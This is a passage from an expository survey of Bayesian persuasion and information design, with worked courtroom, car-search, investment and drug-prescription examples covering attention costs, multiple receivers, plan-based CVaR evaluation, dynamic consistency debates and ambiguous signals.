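| Test | Message | Probability | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Pass" | 5/6 | 0.6 |
| A | "Fail" | 1/6 | 0 |
| B | "Excellent" | 0.4 | 1 |
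| B | "Fair" | 1/6 | 0.6 |
| B | "Poor" | 13/30 | 0 |

With test A, a buyer who takes the cars that pass has u = 0.5 + (1/6) × 0.9u, so u is about 0.59. Waiting is then worth about 0.53, so she is right to take a car with an expected quality of 0.6. With test B, a buyer who takes only cars rated "excellent" has u = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9u, so u is about 0.87. Because waiting is now worth about 0.78, she is right to refuse a car with that expected quality.

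"Pass" and "fair" give the same posterior, but the buyer buys after only one of them. She is pickier under test B because she will probably find an excellent car soon. If the sender controlled only the test on the present car, the value of waiting would be fixed and her choice would depend only on her posterior.

Noise can still be very useful to a sender here. Suppose a website earns a fee for every car the buyer looks at, so it wants her to refuse as many as possible. She takes the first car if the website reveals nothing, and refuses half of them if it reveals everything. The website could instead report "sound" for 2/11 of the sound cars, chosen at random, and "unclear" for all other cars. An unclear car has an expected quality of 0.45. Searching is worth 0.5 to her, so waiting is also worth 0.45, and she is indifferent and willing to refuse. She turns down ten cars out of eleven and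 is no better off than if she had bought the first one.

In Mekonnen and colleagues' own model, a seller charges for each test and cannot commit to future tests or prices. Quality varies continuously, and the seller's best test passes goods above a cut-off. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and δ is again 0.9. A buyer without tests would settle for a good of quality 0.45, and one with free, perfect tests would hold out for about 0.63. The seller passes goods above 0.63 and charges about 0.086 per test. If he revealed that a good had quality 0.5, the buyer would take it and stop paying. He therefore fails it along with every other good below 0.63. Failed goods have an average quality of 0.31, so she moves on. She accepts the same goods as she would with free, perfect tests, but the fees take away everything she gains from the testing.

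### A judge who must take the trouble to read

A receiver may also have to decide whether a message is worth reading. In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024), she knows the signal and chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is the probability that she sees the message. Effort lowers her payoff by λk(e), where k is a known function and λ measures how hard she finds it to pay attention. If she misses the message, she acts on the prior.

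The receiver's effort depends on how much she expects the whole signal to improve her decision, which no single posterior determines. In the courtroom, suppose the effort of reading the report is as bad for the judge as 5 wrong verdicts per 100 defendants. An investigation that produces posteriors of 0 and 0.6 equally often would raise her share of correct verdicts from 70 to 80 per cent, so she reads the report and convicts at 0.6. An investigation that produces 0.6 a tenth of the time and about 0.27 otherwise would raise that share by only two percentage points, so she leaves the report unread and acquits everyone, including the defendants for whom the correct posterior is 0.6.

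The prosecutor's usual best signal doesn't improve her accuracy, so she won't read the report if reading costs anything at all. He has to make the report worth her while. Let λ be the cost of reading, measured as a share of verdicts. If "guilty" goes to every guilty defendant and to a fraction y of the innocent ones, her accuracy rises by 0.3 − 0.7y. He raises y until this gain equals λ, and his payoff is

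0.3 + 0.7y = 0.6 − λ

| Cost of reading, λ | Best signal | Full disclosure | Value of noise | Posterior after "guilty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| above 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not read |

When the cost of reading rises, the value of noise falls by the same amount, and at λ = 0.3 only full disclosure is worth reading.

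Dall'Ara finds that costly attention also pushes the sender towards disclosure in a richer setting, where the state varies continuously and the receiver privately knows both her cost of attention and how high the state must be for her to act. If the distribution of these thresholds has a single peak, it is optimal for the sender to reveal low states exactly and send the same message for all high states. A film distributor might reveal exactly how bad its bad films are and call all the others "recommended". For costs that are proportional to effort and the same for every receiver, Dall'Ara proves that the sender reveals more states when attention has a small cost than when it is free.

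Some senders, such as a dictator whose state television sells advertising, want attention for its own sake. Dall'Ara shows that such a sender may use two messages for the high states instead of one, because the extra detail draws in more viewers.

### Expectations that the signal raises

People often judge an outcome against what they had expected, and feel a shortfall more strongly than a gain of the same size. Murra-Anton and colleagues model such a receiver by giving her a reference point r. They build on Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's idea that expectations determine the reference point.

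Imagine an investor whose project will earn 1 or lose 1, while staying out earns 0. She adds to each outcome the amount by which it exceeds r, or subtracts three times the amount by which it falls short. If p is the probability of success and r is between 0 and 1, she invests when

p ≥ 2 / (3 + r)

High hopes make her bolder, because staying out would now feel like a loss.

The effect of the signal depends on how she forms r. In one version of Murra-Anton and colleagues' model, r is the project's expected return averaged over all the posteriors. That average equals the expected return at the prior under every signal, so she is posterior-sufficient. Their shopper who shortlists the few products with the highest expected payoffs before any message arrives is also posterior-sufficient. Those payoffs are averages over the posteriors too, so every signal leads to the same shortlist.

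In another version, r is what she would earn on average by investing whenever the expected return was positive, so more informative signals raise r. We can apply the two car tests to her project, with "sound" now meaning success. Under test A, r = 1/6 and the threshold is 0.63, so she does not invest at a posterior of 0.6. Under test B, r = 0.43 and the threshold is 0.58, so she invests at 0.6. The car buyer did the opposite, accepting at 0.6 under A and refusing under B.

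### When the sender can still merge messages

The envelope no longer applies to these receivers, but the sender may still need only action recommendations. Let G be the distribution of posteriors under a given signal. Let H be the distribution obtained by replacing, for each action, all the posteriors at which the receiver takes it with their weighted average. Murra-Anton and colleagues' pooling condition requires each action still to be best for her at its averaged posterior when the distribution is H. Given a fixed rule for ties, they prove that the recommendation principle holds at every prior if and only if this condition holds for every G. For a posterior-sufficient receiver, the change from G to H doesn't affect which action is best at a given posterior, so the condition reduces to convex action regions.

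An easier test is sufficient but not necessary. For any fixed G, the posteriors at which the receiver takes a given action must form a convex set, and G may affect her only through averages of functions that are linear on each such set. Merging messages that lead to the same action then leaves those averages unchanged.

The car buyer meets this condition because the value of waiting depends only on how often she buys and on the average quality of what she buys. If test B's "fair" and "poor" become a single "don't buy", the expected quality after that message is 1/6, waiting is still worth 0.78, and she still refuses. Pass/fail tests are therefore enough for any sender whose payoff depends only on what she does. The inattentive receiver also meets the condition, because the signal affects her effort only through its average benefit to her decision. She might not meet it if the effort of reading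 depended nonlinearly on the posteriors. Merging messages might then make a report easier to read, so she would read it more often and act differently.

Murra-Anton and colleagues show that convex action regions are not enough by themselves, using the example of a chief executive deciding whether to invest in a project. Investing gives her β plus the project's expected value to shareholders, where a good project is worth 1 and a bad one −1. Only she sees the report on the project. If none of the report's possible messages would have made the expected value zero or more, she cannot pretend that she invested for the shareholders, and she loses ψ in reputation if she invests.

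Let β be 0.5 and ψ be 0.6, and suppose the report gives a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.2, 0.3 with probability 0.2, and 0 otherwise. The message that leads to 0.5 provides the excuse, so she invests at both 0.5 and 0.3. If the sender merges those two messages into a single message, "invest", the posterior after it is 0.4 and the expected value is −0.2. No message now provides an excuse, so she stays out.

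The loss-averse investor can also fail the pooling condition. Murra-Anton and colleagues conclude that she satisfies it even when r depends on the signal, because they reason that she invests exactly when the expected return is positive. But loss aversion makes her require more than a positive expected return. Suppose a signal gives posteriors of 0.65 and 0.6 with probability 0.2 each, and 0 otherwise. Then r is 0.1 and her threshold is 0.645, so she invests only at 0.65. The message that leads to 0.6 raises her hopes even though it doesn't persuade her to invest. If the sender merges it with the bad news into a single "stay out" message, r falls to 0.06, her threshold rises to 0.654, and she no longer invests at 0.65.

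### Several receivers

With more than one receiver, even messages that carry no information about the state can change what people do. Suppose two friends each choose one of two cafés and care only about ending up in the same one. If an organiser tosses a coin and sends both of them the result, they can go to the café that the coin picks and be sure of meeting. If he tosses a separate coin for each friend, and they follow their coins, they meet only half the time. In both cases, neither friend learns anything about the coffee, and each is equally likely to visit either café.

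Kamenica and Gentzkow identify two cases in which their method still works easily. If every message is public, the receivers share a posterior and the sender can work out what follows from it. If messages are private but each receiver cares only about her own action, and the sender's payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each receiver, he can persuade them one at a time. The method fails when receivers care about each other's actions and the sender can send them private messages. A bidder in an auction, for example, may bid differently at the same belief if she thinks her rivals are well informed.

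A sender in this position needs *joint recommendations*. Bergemann and Morris describe them as a rule that gives the probability of each combination of actions in each state. If the receivers already have information of their own, the rule may depend on that too. With two receivers and no private information, write σ(a₁, a₂ | ω) for the probability of recommending a₁ to one and a₂ to the other. The receiver who hears a₁ obeys if, for every alternative a₁′,

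Σ μ₀(ω) σ(a₁, a₂ | ω) [u₁(a₁, a₂, ω) − u₁(a₁′, a₂, ω)] ≥ 0

summed over states and over the other receiver's actions. A similar condition applies to the other receiver. Each recommendation therefore also carries information about what the other person will do. The organiser could not use recommendations to keep the friends apart, because a friend who heard "left" would know that the other had heard "right", and would go right. The conditions are linear in σ, so the sender still faces a linear programme.

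With several receivers, noise can make their actions less alike, a purpose it doesn't have with a single receiver. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, describe competing firms that want to know demand but also want to avoid all expanding at once. The signals that are best for the firms jointly give each one its own noisy estimate of demand, with errors independent across firms. Public messages are better where people gain from acting alike, as depositors do when deciding whether to run on a bank.

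### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Joint recommendations are enough if the receivers maximise expected utility and the sender can choose which equilibrium they play. The friends' game had several equilibria, including one in which they ignored the coin and always went left. In *Persuasion of interacting receivers* (2026), Zeng works through an example from Stephen Morris and colleagues in which the sender must prepare for the worst equilibrium.

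Two firms decide whether to invest, and demand is equally likely to be good or bad. Investing costs 7 for Firm 1 and 8 for Firm 2. A firm that invests earns 9 if demand is good, plus 3 if the other firm also invests. A firm that stays out earns 0. The sender wants as many firms as possible to invest.

If the sender could choose the equilibrium, he would tell Firm 1 to invest every time, and Firm 2 to invest whenever demand is good and 80 per cent of the time when it is bad. On average 1.9 firms would then invest, with Firm 2 expecting exactly 0 from investing and Firm 1 slightly more. But if each firm expects the other to stay out, both will stay out.

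To rule this out, the sender uses two messages for each firm, either of which leads it to invest. The table shows how often he sends each pair in 72 cases.

| Message to Firm 1 | Message to Firm 2 | Good demand | Bad demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | 28 | 8 |
| B | C | 8 | 1 |
| B | D | 0 | 9 |
| "Stay out" | "Stay out" | 0 | 18 |

After A, Firm 1 breaks even by investing alone, since 28 × 2 = 8 × 7. The same is true of Firm 2 after C. If the sender removes a small share of the bad cases from the top two rows, Firm 1 strictly prefers to invest after A, and Firm 2 after C, whatever the other firm does. Firm 2 can work this out, so after D it knows that Firm 1 will invest in the 36 cases where Firm 1 has A. That is just enough to make Firm 2 invest, even if Firm 1 stays out in the other nine. After B, Firm 1 knows that Firm 2 will invest whether it has C or D, so Firm 1 invests too. It does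 so even though it now puts the chance of good demand at 8 in 18, lower than at the start.

If the sender replaced both A and B with "invest", and did the same with C and D, both firms staying out would again be an equilibrium. A and C matter because they give each firm a reason to be confident that the other will invest.

| What the sender does | Firms investing on average |
|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 |
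| Reveals demand | 1 |
| Sends the best public messages, worst equilibrium | 1.29 |
| Sends the best private messages, worst equilibrium | 1.5 |
| Sends the best private messages, equilibrium of his choice | 1.9 |

Recommendations can also fail when the sender may choose the equilibrium, if people care about each other's motives. In another of Zeng's examples, two people decide whether to be generous, and others are equally likely to be watching or not. Person 1 is generous if she is at least 90 per cent sure that others are watching. Person 2 likes to return sincere generosity. If she is at least 80 per cent sure that nobody is watching, she is generous when Person 1 is at least 50 per cent likely to be generous. If she is less sure, she suspects that Person 1's generosity is for show, and is generous only when Person 1 is at most 50 per cent likely to be generous.

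The sender's best signal gives Person 2 two messages that each make her generous. After one, she is 80 per cent sure that nobody is watching and certain that Person 1 will be generous. After the other, both probabilities are 50 per cent. Merging the messages would change the probabilities to 52 and 54 per cent, and she would refuse to be generous.

Zeng's remedy is for each message to specify a category of beliefs as well as an action, much as Chen's signals specify the worst cases. The first categories are defined by thresholds on the probabilities of states and of other people's actions. The next are defined by thresholds on the probability that other people's beliefs fall into particular categories, and so on. If these categories separate all the beliefs at which a receiver behaves differently, the sender needs no other messages.

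### What the receiver already knows

A single receiver may have information that the sender can't see. Kamenica and Gentzkow let her observe a private clue r, which has probability χ(r | ω) in state ω. At a given posterior for the sender, her action now depends on the clue, so he averages over it:

v̂(μ) = Σ v(â(μ, r), ω) χ(r | ω) μ(ω)

summed over states and clues. He can then draw the envelope as before. This works because, once the state is given, the clue is independent of the message. If the two are correlated, the posterior of someone who sees only the message no longer determines how the receiver is likely to act.

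Bergemann and Morris's example is a regulator who wants to stop a depositor from withdrawing her money. Her bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Leaving the money in pays her y if the bank is solvent and −1 if it isn't, and withdrawing pays 0. If y is 0.9 and the depositor has no other information, the regulator does best by telling her to leave the money in whenever the bank is solvent and 90 per cent of the time when it isn't. She then withdraws 5 per cent of the time.

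Now suppose she has read a newspaper report that is right 70 per cent of the time. If the regulator knows what she read, he can adapt his message to it. After good news he always tells her to stay, which adds nothing to what she knows. After bad news he always tells her to stay if the bank is solvent, and does so 39 per cent of the time if it is not. Someone who knew only that the regulator had said "stay" would think the bank 64 per cent likely to be solvent. A message that did not depend on what the depositor had read could also bring that person to 64 per cent, but a depositor with bad news would still withdraw after hearing it. She stays after the adapted message because she knows that the regulator says "stay" less readily to people who have read bad news.

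| The depositor's own information | The regulator's signal | Chance of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Best signal | 5% |
| Report, right 70% of the time | Best signal independent of the report | 31% |
| Report, right 70% of the time | Best signal adapted to the report | 21.5% |

The regulator can restore the usual method by treating the newspaper report as part of the state, because a posterior over both the bank's condition and the report determines what the depositor does. Bergemann and Morris find that if he doesn't know what she read, he gains nothing in this example by asking her and choosing a signal based on her answer, compared with using a single signal for everyone. She would give whichever answer got her the more useful advice.

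## When the receiver evaluates a whole plan before the message arrives

So far, every receiver has chosen her action after hearing the message, which is called *interim evaluation*. Under *ex-ante evaluation*, she ranks whole plans before the message arrives and keeps to the best one. A *plan* gives one action for each possible message. For example, after the prosecutor announces his investigation but before the report arrives, a judge could choose a verdict for each possible report, then apply the one that matches the report she receives.

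An expected-utility maximiser reaches the same verdicts either way. If a(s) is the action that her plan gives after message s, the plan is worth

Σ τ(s) U(a(s), μₛ)

summed over messages. Each verdict appears in only one term, so she finds the best plan by choosing the best verdict for each message separately. Interim evaluation does exactly that.

CVaR can't be split into a sum over messages like this, because it averages the worst fraction r of all the outcomes the plan could produce, whichever messages lead to them. Whether a correct conviction after one message falls within that fraction depends on what she does after the others. The two kinds of evaluation can therefore disagree when she applies a nonlinear score to the whole plan. They would agree if she instead computed CVaR after each message and averaged the results, since the plan's value would again be a sum over messages.

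### The CVaR judge makes a plan

Chen applies CVaR only at the posterior, so the planning judge below is an illustration that uses the same formula. The judge's payoffs are again 1 for a correct conviction, −1 for a wrongful one and 0 for any acquittal, and the prior is 0.3.

Suppose her plan convicts every guilty defendant, and let x be the probability that a defendant is both innocent and convicted. Her payoff is −1 with probability x, 0 with probability 0.7 − x, and 1 with probability 0.3.

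If r is at most 0.7, the worst fraction r contains no correct convictions, so nothing offsets a wrongful one. The plan scores below zero unless x is zero. If r is above 0.7, some correct convictions do count, and for small x the score is

(r − 0.7 − x) / r

Acquitting everyone always scores 0, so the judge accepts the plan only if x is at most r − 0.7, or zero when r is below 0.7. The prosecutor's payoff is 0.3 + x, so the most he can get is the larger of 0.3 and r − 0.4. He cannot do better by letting some guilty defendants go, because he would lose their convictions and the judge would tolerate fewer mistakes.

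For r up to 0.7, the prosecutor gets only the 0.3 he would get from full disclosure, so adding noise gains him nothing. With an interim judge and r = 0.7, he would get about 0.46. The 0.3 depends on the judge breaking ties in his favour, because convicting only the proven guilty scores 0 in this range, the same as acquitting everyone. But convicting only the proven guilty does better than acquitting everyone if the defendant is guilty, and no worse if he is innocent.

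The defence lawyer, who wants acquittals and faces a prior of 0.9, fares differently. As before, the judge breaks ties in the lawyer's favour.

| r | Prosecutor, interim judge | Prosecutor, planning judge | Defence lawyer, interim judge | Defence lawyer, planning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.462 | 0.3 | 0.286 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
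| 0.25 | 0.343 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Full disclosure gives the lawyer 0.1, so noise gains him another 0.1 in every row of the last column. When the judge plans in advance, the prosecutor no longer gains from noise at low r, but the lawyer still gains as much as he would with an expected-utility judge.

Chen's formula for CVaR explains the difference. It uses the best value of b, and for any fixed b the score depends only on the average shortfall of payoffs below b, which can be split into a sum over messages. If b is 1, an acquittal falls short by 1, a wrongful conviction by 2, and a correct conviction by 0, so the judge convicts when the posterior probability of guilt is at least one half. If b is 0, only wrongful convictions fall short, so she convicts only when she is certain. The best plan is the better of these two. With any given signal, the planning judge therefore behaves like one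 of two expected-utility judges, and the whole signal determines which one. When 90 per cent of defendants are guilty and r is above 0.2, she always behaves like the first. When 30 per cent are guilty, she behaves like the second unless the signal lets her convict enough guilty people.

*Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (Bade, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion about people who dislike not knowing the probabilities. If such a person always follows through on her best plan, she behaves as some expected-utility maximiser would.

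### One posterior, two verdicts

The planning judge is not posterior-sufficient. Let r be 0.9 and compare two investigations, each of which reports either "guilty" or "innocent". With 100 defendants, she ignores the ten best outcomes and adds up the other 90:

| | First investigation | Second investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants reported "guilty" | 30 guilty, 10 innocent | 9 guilty, 3 innocent |
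| Posterior after "guilty" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ten best outcomes if she convicts them | 10 correct convictions | 9 correct convictions, 1 acquittal |
| Total of the other 90 | 20 − 10 = 10 | −3 |
| Her plan after "guilty" | convict | acquit |

At a posterior of 0.75, an interim judge with the same r would convict under both investigations, because her threshold is 0.55. The planning judge convicts only when the investigation catches enough guilty people for some of them to fall outside the best ten. The prosecutor's payoff at that posterior is therefore 1 under the first investigation and 0 under the second. Since his payoff again depends on more than the posterior, he can't find the best investigation by drawing a concave envelope over posteriors.

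The sender can still rely on recommendations. If he merges two messages for which the receiver's plan prescribes the same verdict, each outcome of that plan keeps the same probability. Merging removes only the plans that treat the two messages differently, and she ranked none of those above her chosen plan. This holds for any score that depends only on the probabilities of a plan's outcomes. Under interim evaluation, a nonlinear score had the opposite effect, because the envelope still applied but merging messages could fail.

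### When the judge wants to abandon her plan

Now suppose r is 0.7 and the prosecutor runs the first investigation. If the judge convicts the 40 defendants reported "guilty", the worst 70 outcomes are 10 wrongful convictions and 60 acquittals. That plan scores −10/70, or about −0.14, so the judge plans to acquit everyone instead.

Then the report comes back "guilty". If she re-evaluates the verdicts at this point, she considers only the 40 defendants who get that report. The worst 28 outcomes of convicting them are 10 wrongful convictions and 18 correct ones, which average about 0.29, so she now wants to convict.

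The reversal can also go the other way. Suppose r is 0.9 and an investigation reports "confession" for 20 guilty defendants, "match" for 10 guilty and 9 innocent ones, and "nothing found" for the rest. Her best plan is to convict after either "confession" or "match", which scores 11/90, while convicting after "confession" alone scores 10/90. But if she reconsiders after hearing "match", she wants to acquit, because the posterior is only 0.53.

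Decision theorists describe the conflict using two principles, both defined in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill, 2020). *Dynamic consistency* requires a person's ranking of plans to agree with her preferences once the situation she planned for arises. *Consequentialism* requires her to consider only what can still happen when she decides. A judge who scores plans by CVaR, then rescores the verdicts by CVaR at the posterior, satisfies consequentialism but is dynamically inconsistent. She would be dynamically consistent if she stuck to her plan because she still counted the outcomes of the other messages, but counting them violates consequentialism.

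### Hammond's case for letting the past go

Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that a rational person must obey the independence axiom. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the argument for *decision trees*, diagrams whose branching points are either choices or chance events. He assumes that a theory of choice should cover every finite tree, and adds two principles:

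- **Consistency in subtrees.** At any point in a tree, a person chooses as she would if the tree began there.
- **Consequentialism.** If two trees offer the same probability distributions over outcomes, she ends up with the same ones in both.

Hammond's use of "consequentialism" differs from Hill's, which is closer to Hammond's consistency in subtrees.

To derive independence, suppose someone prefers lottery L to lottery M. She chooses between L and M if a coin lands heads, and gets a third lottery N if it lands tails. By consistency in subtrees, she chooses L after heads. Now suppose she must instead choose before the toss between "L if heads, N if tails" and "M if heads, N if tails". This tree offers the same distributions as the first, so by consequentialism she must choose the option with L, as the independence axiom requires. If her choices also never change abruptly as the probabilities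 vary, she maximises expected utility.

In the courtroom with r = 0.7, let L be convicting the 40 defendants reported "guilty", M acquitting them, and N acquitting the other 60. The judge prefers L to M when she compares them alone, but she prefers M mixed with N to L mixed with N. If she decides after each report, her verdicts depend on when she decides, which violates Hammond's consequentialism, but if she keeps to her plan, she violates consistency in subtrees.

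Hammond finds consistency in subtrees almost tautological, because once the report has arrived, the judge faces only the remaining choices, and an earlier recommendation has no bearing on them. If she thinks breaking a resolution matters in itself, he would count the breach as a consequence. He accepts that this can make consequentialism a tautology, since one could list anything as a consequence, and says it has meaning only once someone specifies which consequences are relevant. His argument therefore applies to the planning judge only if she cares about nothing but convictions and acquittals. If she also cares about keeping her word, the payoff table omits a relevant consequence.

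### Machina on risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the requirement that a decision maker ignore the past. Someone violates independence because she doesn't value each part of a gamble separately from the rest. Requiring her to ignore the other branches once she reaches one therefore assumes a separability that her preferences lack. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote him as saying that a risk she ran but that did not materialise is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and still matters to her later choices.

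In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the loser asks her to toss again, arguing that she has just shown she prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child. She refuses because he has already had his chance. An observer who considered only what could still happen would think her inconsistent.

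The Allais choices have the same structure. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) gives a version in which many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If someone with these preferences draws one of 100 tickets and chooses only after learning that it isn't one of the first 89, she faces the same choice in both problems, between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If she ignores the past, she must choose the same way both times, which contradicts one of her original preferences. On Machina's view she can choose differently, because she has missed a likely $1 million in the first problem and escaped a likely outcome of nothing in the second.

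Gul and Lantto find Machina's objection persuasive but think that it excuses too much. They propose *weak consequentialism*, which requires that an option that was among the best at the start still be among the best later, provided that it is still available and the person has gained no new options. She has lost nothing she wanted and been offered nothing new, so she has no reason for disappointment or elation. They prove that, given consistent and continuous preferences that always favour better prizes, this condition is equivalent to *betweenness*, which means that someone who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Betweenness is weaker than independence and allows many of the choices that expected utility cannot explain. They set aside the example of the mother as a case about fairness.

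The planning judge fails even this weaker test. Suppose r is 0.7 and each defendant is guilty with probability 0.65. Convicting everyone and acquitting everyone both score 0. If she tosses a coin for each defendant and convicts only on heads, she expects 17.5 wrongful convictions, 32.5 correct ones and 50 acquittals per 100 defendants. The worst 70 outcomes include only 2.5 of the correct convictions, so the score is −15/70, or about −0.21. Convicting was one of her best options at the start and is still available when the coin lands heads, but her plan rules it out. So Machina's defence explains why she might count risks that she has already run, but disappointment or elation alone doesn't justify how she counts them.

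### Wakker on refusing free information

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, gives a more practical defence of independence, and argues that anyone who violates it will sometimes turn down free information. The judge with r = 0.7 is an example. Without the investigation, she acquits everyone and scores 0. With it, she foresees that she will convict after "guilty", and that plan scores −0.14 when evaluated before the message arrives. If she cannot stop herself from convicting, she does better to refuse the report.

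Wakker assumes that the receiver will choose what she prefers when the time comes, and that she can foresee this. She might want to commit to a later choice now, but she can't. He says he does not need to assume dynamic consistency, which a critic of expected utility may reject. He also assumes that the information is free and does not change her wishes or make the decision more or less pleasant to think about. If the information did have such effects, a judge might refuse a report for reasons unrelated to the independence axiom, such as fear of press coverage.

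Jordan Howard Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, shows that not every violation leads to a refusal. In Wakker's set-up, one chance event settles both gambles she is choosing between. If a separate event settled each one, news about both could help her pick the luckier gamble, and she might welcome it. Wakker agrees that he himself has shown only that some situation exists in which she would refuse.

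*The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (1991) proves that perfect information never has negative value for someone who satisfies a weak dominance axiom. The planning judge never objects to full disclosure, because it lets her convict the guilty without mistakes. She objects only to reports so noisy that she would be tempted to convict too many innocent people.

Hill offers another reply, developed mainly for people who do not know the probabilities. He argues that dynamic consistency should apply to the messages a person expects, which may differ from those in the theorist's decision tree. On this view, a person turns down information only if accepting it would compromise other information she expected to receive. This reply does little to help the judge, because the prosecutor announces his signal and she knows which messages it can send.

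The most direct answer is to let the judge commit to a plan, which Wakker's agent cannot do. She can then always plan to ignore the report, so receiving it never lowers her score. More detailed reports only add to the plans she can choose from. A nonlinear score is therefore not enough to make her refuse information, because she would also have to be unable to commit to a plan.

### What she needs to keep to her plan

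An outside constraint would be enough to hold the judge to her plan. She could leave sealed instructions with a clerk, or a legal rule could fix the verdict for each kind of report. Without such a constraint, she needs a reason to follow her plan when the report arrives. Machina answers that her later preferences take account of outcomes that could have happened but didn't. She must then remember the whole signal and what she would have done after each of its other messages. According to *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Edward McClennen thinks a person can carry out her plan without changing her preferences. Teddy Seidenfeld thinks the better course isn't available to her, so she isn't irrational for failing to take it.

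*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* traces this disagreement to what the person ultimately wants. If she values gambles for their own sake, each of her choices serves the attitudes she has at the time, and it is hard to show that changing course is irrational. If she values them only for the outcomes they may bring, giving something up to bind herself is a sure loss. With r = 0.7, the judge would give up as much as 0.14 to be bound to acquit, although she could acquit everyone without giving up anything. But if only outcomes matter to her, nothing forces her to follow her later ranking, so she can avoid the loss by keeping to her plan. Neither view requires her to maximise expected utility.

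She also has to decide where the plan starts. In the same set of commentaries, Irving LaValle concludes from Wakker's argument that people who violate independence should choose whole plans in advance, but warns that this is a heavy burden. They cannot cut a decision tree short at a convenient point, because distant branches can affect the choice at hand. Suppose r is 0.9 and half of all cases collapse before they reach court, at a payoff of 0 to the judge. Under the prosecutor's best signal, she convicts half of the defendants who reach court if she plans only for their cases, but only 40 per cent of them if she also counts the collapsed cases. An interim judge would ignore the collapsed cases.

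The prosecutor's best signal never gives the judge a reason to abandon her plan. At r = 0.7 or below, he does best to disclose everything, and any judge would convict a defendant who is certainly guilty. At r = 0.9, his best signal gives a posterior of 0.6, above the interim threshold of 0.55, so she would convict even if she reconsidered. Her ability to keep to a plan matters because it deters him from choosing noisier signals. At r = 0.7, he could get an interim judge to convict 46 defendants per 100, 16 of them innocent. The planning judge would acquit after that signal, but this deters him only if he believes she would do so.

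A right to refuse the investigation would protect her just as well. Suppose she scores investigations in advance by CVaR but cannot keep to a plan. She refuses any investigation if the verdicts she foresees giving score below zero, and acquits instead. The prosecutor must then keep x within the same limit as before, so he again gets the larger of 0.3 and r − 0.4.

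## Signals whose probabilities the receiver does not know

So far the sender has always announced how likely each message is in each state, so the receiver can work out how often a noisy test will mislead her. The sender could instead commit to a set of signals and select one by a process whose probabilities neither party knows. For example, he could leave the choice to a third party, or draw a ball from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities *ambiguity*. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people are *ambiguity-averse*, meaning that they prefer to bet on an urn with known proportions, whichever colour they are betting on.

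Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the prosecutor uses one of two laboratories. Both report a match for every guilty defendant, but laboratory A also reports a match for 10 of the 70 innocent defendants, and laboratory B for 40. The posterior after a match is therefore 30/40 = 0.75 for A and 30/70 ≈ 0.43 for B. If the judge knows that a fair coin chose the laboratory, the two together form an ordinary noisy signal. A match then covers 30 guilty defendants and on average 25 innocent ones, so her posterior is about 0.55 and she convicts. If she has no idea how the prosecutor's office chose, she can't average the two posteriors because she doesn't know what weights to give them.

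The most common model of what she does next is *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. Let Pₛ be the set of posteriors she gets by applying Bayes's rule to message s under each possible signal in turn. She scores action a by its expected payoff at the worst of them,

min over μ in Pₛ of Σ μ(ω) u(a, ω)

and takes the action with the highest score. If she does this afresh after whichever message arrives, she is updating message by message, which is a form of interim evaluation. With payoffs of 1 for a correct conviction, −1 for a wrongful one and 0 for any acquittal, conviction scores 2 × 0.43 − 1 ≈ −0.14 after a match, so she acquits.

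Ambiguity cannot help the prosecutor with this judge. She convicts only if every posterior in her set is at least one half, so each signal in the set would produce the same convictions if used alone. No ordinary signal convicts more than 60 of every 100 defendants. Acquittal is her safe choice, and ambiguity makes it more attractive. A sender who wants the receiver to make the safe choice can therefore do much better with ambiguity.

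### A report that might mean its opposite

Beauchêne, Li and Li (2018), in *Ambiguous Persuasion*, study such a sender. In one of their examples, which Pahlke (2019), in *A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion*, works through, a drug company wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a generic competitor. The physician's payoffs are:

| | Generic works | Generic fails |
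|---|---|---|
| Prescribes the brand | 2 | 2 |
| Prescribes the generic | 3 | −1 |

She prescribes the brand if the probability that the generic fails is at least 1/4. Suppose the prior probability is 0.1. Under its best ordinary signal, the company reports "fails" for every generic that fails and for a third of those that work. The posterior after "fails" is then 1/4, so she prescribes the brand 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent under full disclosure.

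The company could instead commit to a pair of signals, one that always reports the truth and one that always reports the opposite, with nobody knowing which is in use. If the physician hears "works", the generic certainly works under the first signal and certainly fails under the second. If she hears "fails", the reverse is true. After either message, her set of posteriors is {0, 1}. Her worst-case payoff is −1 from the generic and 2 from the brand, so she always prescribes the brand. No ordinary signal could make her do that, because she would prescribe the generic at the prior.

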